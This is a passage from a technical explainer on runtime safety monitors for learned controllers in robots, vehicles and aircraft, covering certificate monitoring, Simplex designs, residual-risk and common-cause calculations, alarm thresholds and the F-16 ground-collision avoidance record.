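where *c* is a constant, *φ*(*x*) measures how safe the starting state *x* is compared with others, and *γ* describes the whole system. If *γ* is 0.999, the probability halves about every 693 steps. Jang and colleagues train networks to estimate *φ* and *γ* from recorded runs, and tested the method on simulated tasks and a robot arm.

### Monitors built from learned Markov models

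A monitor can also use an explicit model of its unreliable sensors, such as a hidden Markov model. This consists of states that the monitor cannot observe directly, the probabilities of moving between them, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn such models from simulation runs. One of their examples is an aircraft landing while vehicles move across the runway.

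Their models give each transition probability as a range, and the monitor uses the values within those ranges that give the highest risk. Suppose limited data put the probability of a vehicle being on the runway between 2% and 5%. The sensor reports "clear" 95% of the time when the runway is clear and 10% of the time when a vehicle is there. After a "clear" report, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.21% that a vehicle is there if the initial probability is 2%, and 0.55% if it is 5%, so the monitor uses 0.55%.

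The probability ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow as data arrive. They stay wide for situations that rarely occur in the runs, so the monitor overestimates risk where it has little data. The learning algorithm collects more runs from situations where the risk estimate is least certain. In a test with two robots, an ordinary model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the model with ranges hardly ever did. Methods that learned to predict risk directly from the observations, without a model, were less accurate with the same amount of data.

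The monitor's risk estimates are guaranteed to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges. The proof that the ranges converge to the true values also assumes that the designer has listed the right states. When the researchers hid some variables from the learner in a board-game test, the monitor underestimated some risks. On the largest landing model with reported results, which had 10,760 states, every learned monitor's estimates were far from an ideal monitor's.

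### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose to monitor the premises of a safety proof during operation. Their example, from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Closed-loop reachability analysis of the vehicle relied on these assumptions, among others:

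- The vehicle is in a state that the analysis covered.
- It moves as the model predicts, within an error bound.
- The errors in its measured distance and heading relative to the pipeline stay within bounds.
- The error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a bound.
- The detector does not miss an obstacle.
- The detector does not report an obstacle that is not there.

When the detector reports no obstacle, the proof does not need the assumptions about obstacle distance and false reports. When it reports one, the proof needs all the assumptions except the one about missed obstacles, which leaves five. If the monitors give each of the five a 99% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is at least 95%, whether or not the failures are independent. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 95.1%, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. Murky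 water could cause several failures at once, in which case the true figure might be close to 99%.

Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. The vehicle can detect a strong current by comparing its actual movement with the model's prediction. It cannot directly detect a missed obstacle, because that would require knowing the true distance, so the monitor must rely on indirect signs such as a blurred sonar image. A false assumption does not necessarily put the vehicle in danger, since a current may carry it away from an obstacle. The combined confidence is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. The proposal is a position paper and gives no experimental results.

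### Testing a certificate while the machine runs

Proofs about machines with random disturbances often rely on a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose expected value never rises from one step to the next, or falls by a set amount. One kind is a barrier certificate, which is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Low values are therefore safe, whereas high values are safe for the barrier functions used in filters. If the certificate starts at 0.05, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. This bound holds only while the real machine behaves like the model, or like the data from which a network learned the certificate.

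*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, October 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) describe monitors that test this condition during operation. The condition concerns the average, so a single rise in the certificate does not show that the condition has failed. Both monitors accumulate evidence by placing imaginary bets.

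The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step, it sets a stake *λ* using only past observations. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + *λW*, where the score *W* is positive if the certificate rose more than the condition allows on average. As long as the condition holds, the expected score is zero or less, so no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*δ* is then at most *δ*. If the alarm threshold is 20 and the condition always holds, the monitor therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, however long it runs.

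Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that climbs a hill towards a target. In the model, the robot has a 25% chance of slipping backwards on each step. A slip scores ¾ and a forward step scores −¼, so the average score is zero. With a stake of one half, each slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.375 and each forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips on half of its steps on the real slope, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 32 steps. If it slips on 30% of its steps, an alarm takes about 470 steps even with the best fixed stake.

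Small violations are therefore hard to detect. The table shows in how many of 50 runs the monitor raised an alarm, depending on whether it gave equal weight to all the past scores it kept or more weight to those from similar states:

| Change in the system | Alarms, equal weights | Alarms, similar states weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Heating in a building loses 8% | 0 | 50 |
| Controller's corrections lose 5% | 19 | 16 |
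| Controller's corrections lose 20% | 50 | 50 |

In the heating test, the condition failed only in some states, so averaging over all states hid the violation. For the 20% loss, the median time to an alarm was more than 2,200 observations with either weighting. At 20 observations a second, that is nearly two minutes, which may be fast enough to detect gradual wear but not a sudden brake failure. The 5% bound applies to false alarms and sets no general limit on missed violations.

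Cao and colleagues show that a system can violate its certificate without becoming unsafe. In one simulated system with an added disturbance, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe. They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with a learned policy that follows instructions using camera images, and introduced faults such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 or 180 degrees. Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced the share of faulty runs in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 46.11% to 10.56%. In some of the remaining cases, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm.

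For this test, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each run. By their theorem, this raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm from 10% to about 27% per run. With the ordinary threshold, 22.22% of the faulty runs still became unsafe. The limit also applies to each run separately, so a vehicle that makes 20 trips a day with a 5% limit could average one false alarm a day.

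Both monitors calculate the certificate from the measured state, so if perception misses an obstacle, the certificate's value is wrong and the bets may not show the error.

### Alarms that are false or too late

An accurate alarm is of little use if no response can still help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues examined this in *RESCUE* (October 2026) for runtime monitors of learned robot policies, using simulated arms that moved objects, not vehicles. They saved the complete simulation at regular points and restarted it many times from each one. In some restarts the robot continued as before, and in others it first followed a fixed recovery routine of pausing, releasing the object and pulling back. This produced 128,340 alternative endings for 1,562 original runs, 262 of which had failed.

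Developers usually choose a monitor's threshold on one set of data and use it on another. In one study, researchers set each threshold to give 5% false alarms. Three versions of a monitor that reads the policy's internal signals then gave false alarms in an average of 26.5% of successful runs. Their test runs involved tasks held back from development, so the runs were not exchangeable with the data used to set the thresholds. A simpler monitor gave about 7% false alarms with each of the two policies tested, and another gave 2.3%.

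Alarms also often came too late. A robot counted as recoverable while its estimated chance of completing the task was at least 50%. Among failures that were recoverable at some point by continuing alone, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last such point. Alarms at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures for one of the two policies, so the late alarms do not show that the monitors were unusually slow. Recovery often became impossible early in the run. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 were ever recoverable by continuing, compared with 34 when the recovery routine was also available, so a better response can make the same alarm more useful.

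Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping and restarting is worthwhile, counting one restart as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. On their main tests, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. This result does not apply to vehicles, because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. Stopping early therefore saved only time, whereas in a vehicle it could prevent a collision, which does far more harm than an unnecessary stop.

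Common accuracy scores did not reveal these problems. All failed runs lasted the full 220 steps, so a monitor that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly.

### Certified control

A Simplex monitor has a trusted backup for the controller but usually relies on the same perception system as the main controller. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues point out that the safety argument then depends on perception, often the most complicated part of a self-driving car. The monitor could have its own simple perception instead, but they argue that a conventional design cannot meet all three of their goals at once: being verifiable, intervening only when necessary and preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions.

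Snow makes it hard for a monitor to be both accurate and simple enough to verify. A lidar measures distances by sending out laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect some of them. A simple monitor that brakes when a few pulses return from nearby will brake for snow, but one that ignores small numbers of nearby reflections may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would be too complex to verify.

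In certified control, the main controller must provide evidence that its command is safe. It sends the monitor a certificate (a data package, unrelated to the mathematical certificates above) containing the proposed command, selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so a faulty or hostile controller can choose which readings to send but cannot forge them.

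To continue straight ahead, the controller submits a certificate made up of lidar points from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that a laser pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points cover the width and height of the lane and that the gaps between them are small enough. The controller can use any method, including a neural network, to filter out points from snowflakes. If it mistakes a motorcycle for snow, it will have no distant points to submit for that part of the lane, and the monitor will reject the certificate.

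This relies on an answer often being much easier to check than to find. The sensors still have to work correctly, and the size of the permitted gaps determines the smallest obstacle that the check can exclude. The researchers' lidar had only 16 rows of beams. If the rows are 2 degrees apart, they are about 1.7 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres, so a low obstacle could fit between them. Chow and colleagues tested the lidar check on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. They also built a similar check for lane markings, and a version that adds lidar to confirm that the supposed markings are on the ground.

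### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own obstacle detector, but one simple enough to analyse. As *Synergistic Simplex* describes it, the detector groups lidar points by their geometry, without machine learning. Its designers proved that it detects every obstacle whose height *y* and distance *x* satisfy

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the main perception system misses such an obstacle, the monitor brings the car to a full stop.

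The formula also sets a maximum speed. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.3 metres, the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre high from 70 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds can stop within that distance from speeds up to 25 m/s (90 km/h). For an obstacle half a metre high, the distance falls to 20 metres and the maximum speed to 12.7 m/s. The proof covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, but not crossing or oncoming traffic.

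The simple detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may stop for something harmless beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the monitor use the main system's learned lane detection. When the main system misses an obstacle, the car brakes if the obstacle is in its own lane, only releases the accelerator if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is further away.

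Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified learned outputs. In the paper's analysis, the original guarantee still holds if the learned function the monitor uses is independent of the one it guards, meaning that neither supplies information to the other, directly or through other functions. A lane detector can meet this condition, but an image-cleaning step that feeds the obstacle detector cannot, because one fault there could make both the detector and the monitor fail. The paper also excludes functions that use the obstacle detector's output, because its analysis does not cover the resulting feedback loop.

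In simulation, the researchers made the main system miss a stationary obstacle in ten runs per design. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed every time without a monitor and never with either monitor. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route in one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven of ten with its successor. In a separate test, the monitor first sent the planner the obstacle's location and let it replan before forcing a stop, and the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

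The guarantee covers only a failure of obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails at the same time, the monitor may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and ignore it. Suppose a lane error alone has a 20% chance of causing an accident, a missed obstacle has a 90% chance without a working monitor, and a lane error disables the Synergistic Simplex monitor half the time. When both detectors fail, the paper's formulas give an accident probability of 92% without a monitor, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex.

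How often the lane and obstacle outputs fail together therefore matters a great deal. In the experiments, one neural network produced both from the same camera and lidar data. The paper treats the two outputs as independent because neither feeds the other, and assumes that the sensors work and the lanes are correct. On a real car, a dirty lens or a fault in the shared part of the network could corrupt both outputs at once.

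## Calculating how much risk a monitor removes

Developers use testing and simulation to estimate how often a learned controller gives dangerous commands. A monitor and a backup controller stop most of those commands, so the vehicle's residual risk is lower than that estimate. The size of the reduction depends on how often the safeguards fail and how often they fail at the same time as the controller.

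### The residual-risk formula

The calculation needs five numbers:

- *r* is the rate of dangerous commands per hour, meaning commands that would lead to harm if nothing intervened.
- *m* is the probability that the monitor misses such a command or acts too late.
- *b* is the probability that the backup fails to prevent harm after a timely switch.
- *f* is the number of false alarms per hour.
- *s* is the probability that a needless intervention causes harm, for example because the car brakes sharply and another driver runs into it.

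A dangerous command causes harm if the monitor misses it, which has probability *m*. It also causes harm if the monitor catches it and the backup then fails, which has probability (1 − *m*)*b*. Multiplying the sum by *r* gives a rate per hour, and false alarms add *f* × *s*:

residual rate = *r*(*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*) + *f* × *s*.

Take these invented figures: *r* = 10⁻³ per hour, *m* = 10⁻², *b* = 10⁻³, *f* = 0.1 per hour and *s* = 10⁻⁶. The residual rate is

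10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The safeguards reduce how often the vehicle causes harm by a factor of 90, from about once in 1,000 hours to about once in 90,000. Missed detections make up nine tenths of the remaining risk, so a better backup would hardly help.

That conclusion depends on the value of *b*, which is hard to establish by testing. When Jäger and colleagues tested their robot, it went through 70 takeovers without a violation, which showed only that *b* was below about 4%. If *b* were 4%, the residual rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a 20-fold reduction.

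The false-alarm term stays the same when the learned controller improves. In this example it adds 10⁻⁷ per hour, so if *r* fell below about 10⁻⁷, the monitor would cause more harm than it prevented. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring a monitor's safety gain, along with the hazard that remains despite it and the availability lost because of it. The safety gain can be negative, as it was for the gap follower of Musau and colleagues, which collided more often with a monitor and backup than without them.

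### Common-cause failures

The example assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss any dangerous command. Suppose instead that 5% of these commands come from a perception fault that also prevents the monitor from detecting the danger, such as dirt on a lens that the controller and monitor share. The monitor misses all of these and 1% of the rest, so *m* rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%.

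| Source of harm | Events per million hours, no shared fault | Events per million hours, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fault that also blinds the monitor | 0 | 50 |
| Other missed detections | 10 | 9.5 |
| Backup failures | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Harmful false alarms | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 11.1 | 60.5 |

The residual rate is now about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the reduction falls from 90-fold to 17-fold. Even if the safeguards never failed in any other way, the shared fault would limit the reduction to 20-fold. To show with 95% confidence that shared faults cause at most 1% of dangerous commands, a developer would have to examine about 300 such commands and find that none were caused by a shared fault.

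A common-cause failure is a fault that disables several safeguards at once. It can lie in a shared sensor or power supply, or in an assumption that several designers made. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The system had put the healthier-rated of its two fuel computers in control, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. Another unit measured the fuel level independently and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The pumps and the warning both failed because the design wrongly assumed that a fuel computer rated healthy was working properly.

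Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for both. In another invented example, 90% of situations occur in clear weather and 10% in fog:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller gives a dangerous command | 0.01% | 1% | 0.109% |
| Monitor misses a dangerous command | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Both | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

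Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0012%, about an eighth of the true figure. Within each kind of weather the failures are independent, but fog makes both more likely. Littlewood and Miller had derived the general formula for two such components:

probability that both fail = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average failure probabilities. The covariance measures how far the situations that are hard for one component are also hard for the other. It is zero if the difficulties are unrelated, and engineers rarely know its value.

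### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. It came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so the assessors did not expect it to be free of faults and required it to fail in no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

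For a system like the secondary one, an assessor can ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the whole system never fails. A system failure therefore requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still work on this particular demand. To be cautious, assume that it always fails when A does.
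3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. Knowing it does not change the probability that A fails on this one.

The probability of system failure is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B, where *p*A is the probability that A fails on a demand and *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect. Fog does not affect the third step, because a design cannot be perfect in clear weather and imperfect in fog.

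The proof takes both numbers as known. In practice, an assessor has to estimate them, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a third number, *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that such a fault always makes the system fail, which gives

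probability of failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

With the suggested values of *C* = 10⁻⁵, *p*A = 10⁻³ and *p*B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. More reliable channels could not bring it below *C*. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a value below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure, so this method cannot reach the failure rates required in aviation.

A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids *C* by multiplying the two claimed bounds and adding the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails in fewer than one demand in 100 million. If the remaining 15% doubt proves justified, the system may be much worse.

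### How to justify the probability of imperfection

*p*B is the hardest number to support. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for formally verified software, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. Repeated testing can estimate a failure rate, but a single failure shows that B is imperfect. A mathematical proof is strong evidence only if the specification is right. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* draws evidence for *p*B from the operating record of earlier, similar systems. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues require only a "quasi-perfect" channel instead of a perfect one.

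For vehicles, the bound suits a monitor that applies a short, fixed rule, such as comparing the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance. A learned monitor with a measured miss rate does not lower the bound. Such a monitor is known to be imperfect, so *p*B is 1 and the bound is *p*A.

Even with a fixed rule, the claim covers only the rule. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitored property is an imperfect sign of the danger it stands for, and that its accuracy varies from case to case. For example, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, was specified to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and reset part of the electronics. When the aircraft stalled in 1997 and really did roll that fast, the monitor worked exactly as specified, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

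For monitored systems of this kind, they derive a bound on risk per hour:

risk ≤ *c*₁(*M*₁ + *F*A × *p*B₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *F*B × *p*B₂).

The first bracket covers missed failures. *F*A is the failure rate of the main system, *p*B₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching those failures, and *M*₁ is the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors. The second bracket covers false alarms in the same way, with *F*B as the false-alarm rate of an imperfect monitor. The severities of missed failures and false alarms are *c*₁ and *c*₂, respectively.

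With *F*A = 10⁻³ per hour and *p*B₁ = 10⁻³, missed failures of the main system contribute at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. The dirty lens in the earlier example would still add 5 × 10⁻⁵ through *M*₁, so separate sensors would reduce the risk far more than further proofs about the monitor.

### Monitors with measured errors and delays

Most monitors of learned controllers are known to make errors, so the calculation has to use their measured error rates. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes Kaczmarek's model of the monitor as a random sensor with a measured miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of detection delays. Kaczmarek uses these to bound the probability of failure over a limited period.

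The delays matter because a late alarm counts as a miss. Suppose a monitor never reacts to 0.4% of dangerous commands and takes longer than the available 0.3 seconds to react to 0.6% of the rest. Then *m* is about 1%. If a wet road leaves only 0.2 seconds, and 5% of the delays are longer than that, *m* rises to 5.4% although the monitor has not changed.

A larger safety margin gives the monitor time to correct an error. In an example from *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023), a vehicle in the safer of two acceptable conditions can misjudge its risk for two control cycles before it breaks the safe-distance rule. If the monitor checks only every fourth cycle, it may miss the change between conditions and switch too late. Such a margin protects against brief sensor errors but not against a sensor that stays wrong for several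 seconds.

Different situations can produce the same sensor readings, so even an ideal monitor can misjudge a particular situation, and some misses are unavoidable. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calculates the risk after a series of readings as the average of the risks in all possible states, weighted by the probability of each state. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor "cautious" if it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would from the same readings.

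These models also need assumptions about independence. A proof in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) assumes that once the true state is known, the monitor's output gives no further information about whether the system is safe. This assumption fails if the model leaves out a condition that affects both the monitor's output and the system's safety, such as rain that blurs the camera and weakens the brakes.

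Deliberate interference is a harder problem because, as Al-Eryani observes, the errors an attacker causes have no fixed rate. An attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make a safe path and an unsafe one produce identical readings, and a miss rate measured under ordinary conditions is then irrelevant to the risk.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

A monitor that raises the alarm more readily misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms. The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

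Suppose a monitor gives each second of driving a danger score. In ordinary driving, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the controller gives a dangerous command, the curve has the same shape but an average of 6. The table shows harmful events per million hours for two values of *s*, with the earlier values of *r* and *b* and the seconds treated as independent. Without a monitor, the rate would be 1,000.

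| Alarm threshold | Missed detections | False alarms per hour | Harmful events, *s* = 1 in 1,000,000 | Harmful events, *s* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.02% | 22 | 24 | 2,237 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4.9 | 7.2 | 488 |
| 3.5 | 0.62% | 0.84 | 8.0 | 91 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 24 | 35 |
| 4.5 | 6.7% | 0.012 | 68 | 69 |

If a needless stop is nearly harmless, as in an empty car park, a threshold of 3 is the best of the five. If one needless stop in 10,000 causes harm, as might happen on a busy motorway, the best threshold is 4, and a threshold of 2.5 makes the vehicle more than twice as dangerous as it would be with no monitor. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as *r* times the fall in *m* exceeds *s* times the rise in *f*, apart from a small correction for backup failures. Passengers might reject a car that stops needlessly five times an hour, even if that setting is the safest.

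Experiments show the same trade-off, though less smoothly. On the simulated robot arm of Cao and colleagues, the setting that raised the alarm latest, out of three, left 36.11% of faulty runs unsafe, more than three times the share at the earliest setting.

Tsai and Hariri's mission monitor falsely rejected commands most often when it predicted six steps ahead. At eight steps, it falsely rejected 2% of commands. In the same fault-free runs, the vehicle completed between 67% and 100% of its missions, with no clear pattern. All the success rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may be based on as few as six runs.

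A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still not be worth having. In the tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitor with a 2.3% false-alarm rate did more harm than good when its alarms were acted on.

### How interventions change the controller's failure rate

The rate *r* is an average over the situations the controller encounters, and a monitor changes those situations. After an intervention, the car may be stopped in a traffic lane or at an odd angle to it, and the controller's training may have included few such positions.

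Suppose the controller gives dangerous commands 100 times as often as usual during the 30 seconds after it regains control. At a threshold of 4, interventions are so rare that *r* rises by only about 10%. At a threshold of 3, there are 4.9 false alarms an hour, and *r* rises fivefold. With the lower value of *s*, harmful events at a threshold of 3 rise from 7.2 to about 17 per million hours. A threshold of 3.5 now gives about 13, so it becomes the better choice.

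Retraining can lower *r* and still leave most of the risk in place. Phan and colleagues retrain the learned controller on the commands that the monitor blocked. Suppose that the monitor catches 990 of 1,000 dangerous commands, and that retraining eliminates 92% of those 990 but none of the 10 it missed. About 89 dangerous commands remain, including the 10 that the monitor cannot detect. *r* has fallen by a factor of 11, but *m* has risen from 1% to 11%, so the residual rate has barely changed. A developer who combined the new *r* with the old *m* would calculate a residual rate nearly ten times too low. Developers need to measure both again after every retraining, with the monitor switched on.

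*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* avoids this dependence on *r*. For each check, it bounds the probability that the monitor would approve any unrecoverable command, and requires the bound to hold for every history a controller could produce. A separate term covers the chance that the design-time safety argument is wrong. However, the bounds add up over time. At ten checks a second, an hour contains 36,000 checks, so keeping their sum below 10⁻⁵ per hour requires an average of less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per check. Testing cannot demonstrate such a low bound for every possible history, so the evidence would have to come largely from proof.

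### Adjusting the control law to a risk threshold

Engineers can also change the controller itself until its calculated risk is acceptable. Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *PRREACH*, do this for small drones that develop a fault or meet strong wind. Their method starts from an ordinary control law, a matrix of numbers that turns the drone's state into commands, and works as follows:

1. Calculate the region the drone could reach at each time step.
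2. Average a hazard map, such as one of population density, over each region. This gives a hazard probability *p*ₖ for step *k*.
3. Combine the steps into the probability of at least one harmful event, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₜ), where *t* is the number of steps.
4. Find the matrix closest to the original one that keeps this probability below the chosen threshold.

Fronda and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with maps of Philadelphia. They compared new control laws computed before the flight (offline) and after the problem began (online) with the ordinary law. These are averages over 100 flights for the risk of hitting a person:

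| Problem | Risk reduction, offline | Risk reduction, online | Change in final distance to target, offline | Change in final distance to target, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rotor | 24% | 48% | +311% | +43% |
| Sensor error | 8% | 44% | +38% | −28% |
| Wind | 24% | 53% | −4% | −28% |

For collisions with buildings, the average reductions were 3% to 4% offline and 24% to 29% online. The control laws were classical rather than learned, and the method requires linear equations of motion, so it does not apply directly to a neural network.

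The percentages are more informative than the risk values they are calculated from. In one example flight, the calculated risk of hitting a person fell from 0.79 to 0.61, and both values are far too high to be realistic collision probabilities. The hazard map is a smooth curve fitted to population density, and the method treats every position within a region as equally likely.

Computing time is the main obstacle to online use. Calculations took 8 to 54 seconds on average, depending on the problem, and the longest took nearly 400 seconds. The simulated flights lasted 0.25 seconds (25 steps of 0.01 seconds), so a real drone would have finished such a flight long before the new control law was ready.

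## Evidence from aircraft and spacecraft

The accuracy of the residual-risk formula depends on the rates engineers put into it, and few safeguards have operated long enough for engineers to measure those rates. The safeguard with the longest record keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, but it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Learned controllers have flown a fighter, a small robot on the International Space Station and a satellite, but only in short trials.

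Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. A simulation tests a design against a model. A supervised trial tests it on the real machine, under conditions that people choose, and they can stop the trial. Routine operation also exposes it to situations that nobody planned.

### How the F-16 system decides to act

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex monitor with a single backup manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now and compares it with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the predicted path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over. Hobbs and colleagues list the advantages of a fixed manoeuvre over one computed for each emergency: engineers can verify it in advance, it needs little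 onboard computing, and pilots trust it because they are trained to recover the same way.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), and rolling level takes one second. The aircraft loses about 140 metres during the roll. The pull-up then bends its path into an arc. Gravity cancels about one of the five g, which leaves roughly 39 m/s², so the radius of the arc is 200²/39, or about 1,030 metres. Before it is level, the aircraft loses another

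1,030 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 metres.

A recovery that begins 440 metres above the ground would therefore just touch it. The designers call this point zero "time available" and measure earlier recoveries by how many seconds before it they begin.

To find out how early the system could act without being a nuisance, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and to start an aggressive recovery when they felt it was necessary. The pilots then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The results led to the 1.5-second criterion, under which a recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the example, the aircraft descends 141 metres per second, so the system has to act between about 650 and 440 metres above the ground. An error of 50 metres in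 the altitude or the map would reduce that margin by a third of a second.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of precedence, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions, and this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

"Do no harm" means that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or make it uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to interrupt it. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when its nose is at too steep an angle to the airflow. Nor must it act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. For example, if the navigation unit misreported the aircraft's attitude, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate hardware and software tests check for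 such faults.

Under "do not interfere", the system makes no recoveries during landing, and the pilot can switch it off. The pilot can also choose between a normal mode and a mode for low flying, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

In terms of the residual-risk formula, these rules increase missed detections but reduce both the number of false alarms and the harm each one causes. This trade can still save lives overall, because a pilot who distrusts the system can switch it off and lose all protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

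### The save of May 2016

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another F-16, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the student's aircraft level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

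The pilot was unconscious and could not respond to cockpit warnings or radio calls, so only a safeguard that took control automatically could have saved the aircraft.

### What the service record shows

Before the system entered service, testers made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for its fighters. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts the probability of a failed recovery below about 0.18%, if real emergencies resemble the tests. The figure covers only recoveries that have begun, so it excludes cases where the system never activates because the pilot has switched it off or one of the "do no harm" rules applies.

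The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since then. The laboratory's earlier count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The pilot count can exceed the aircraft count because some F-16s have two seats.

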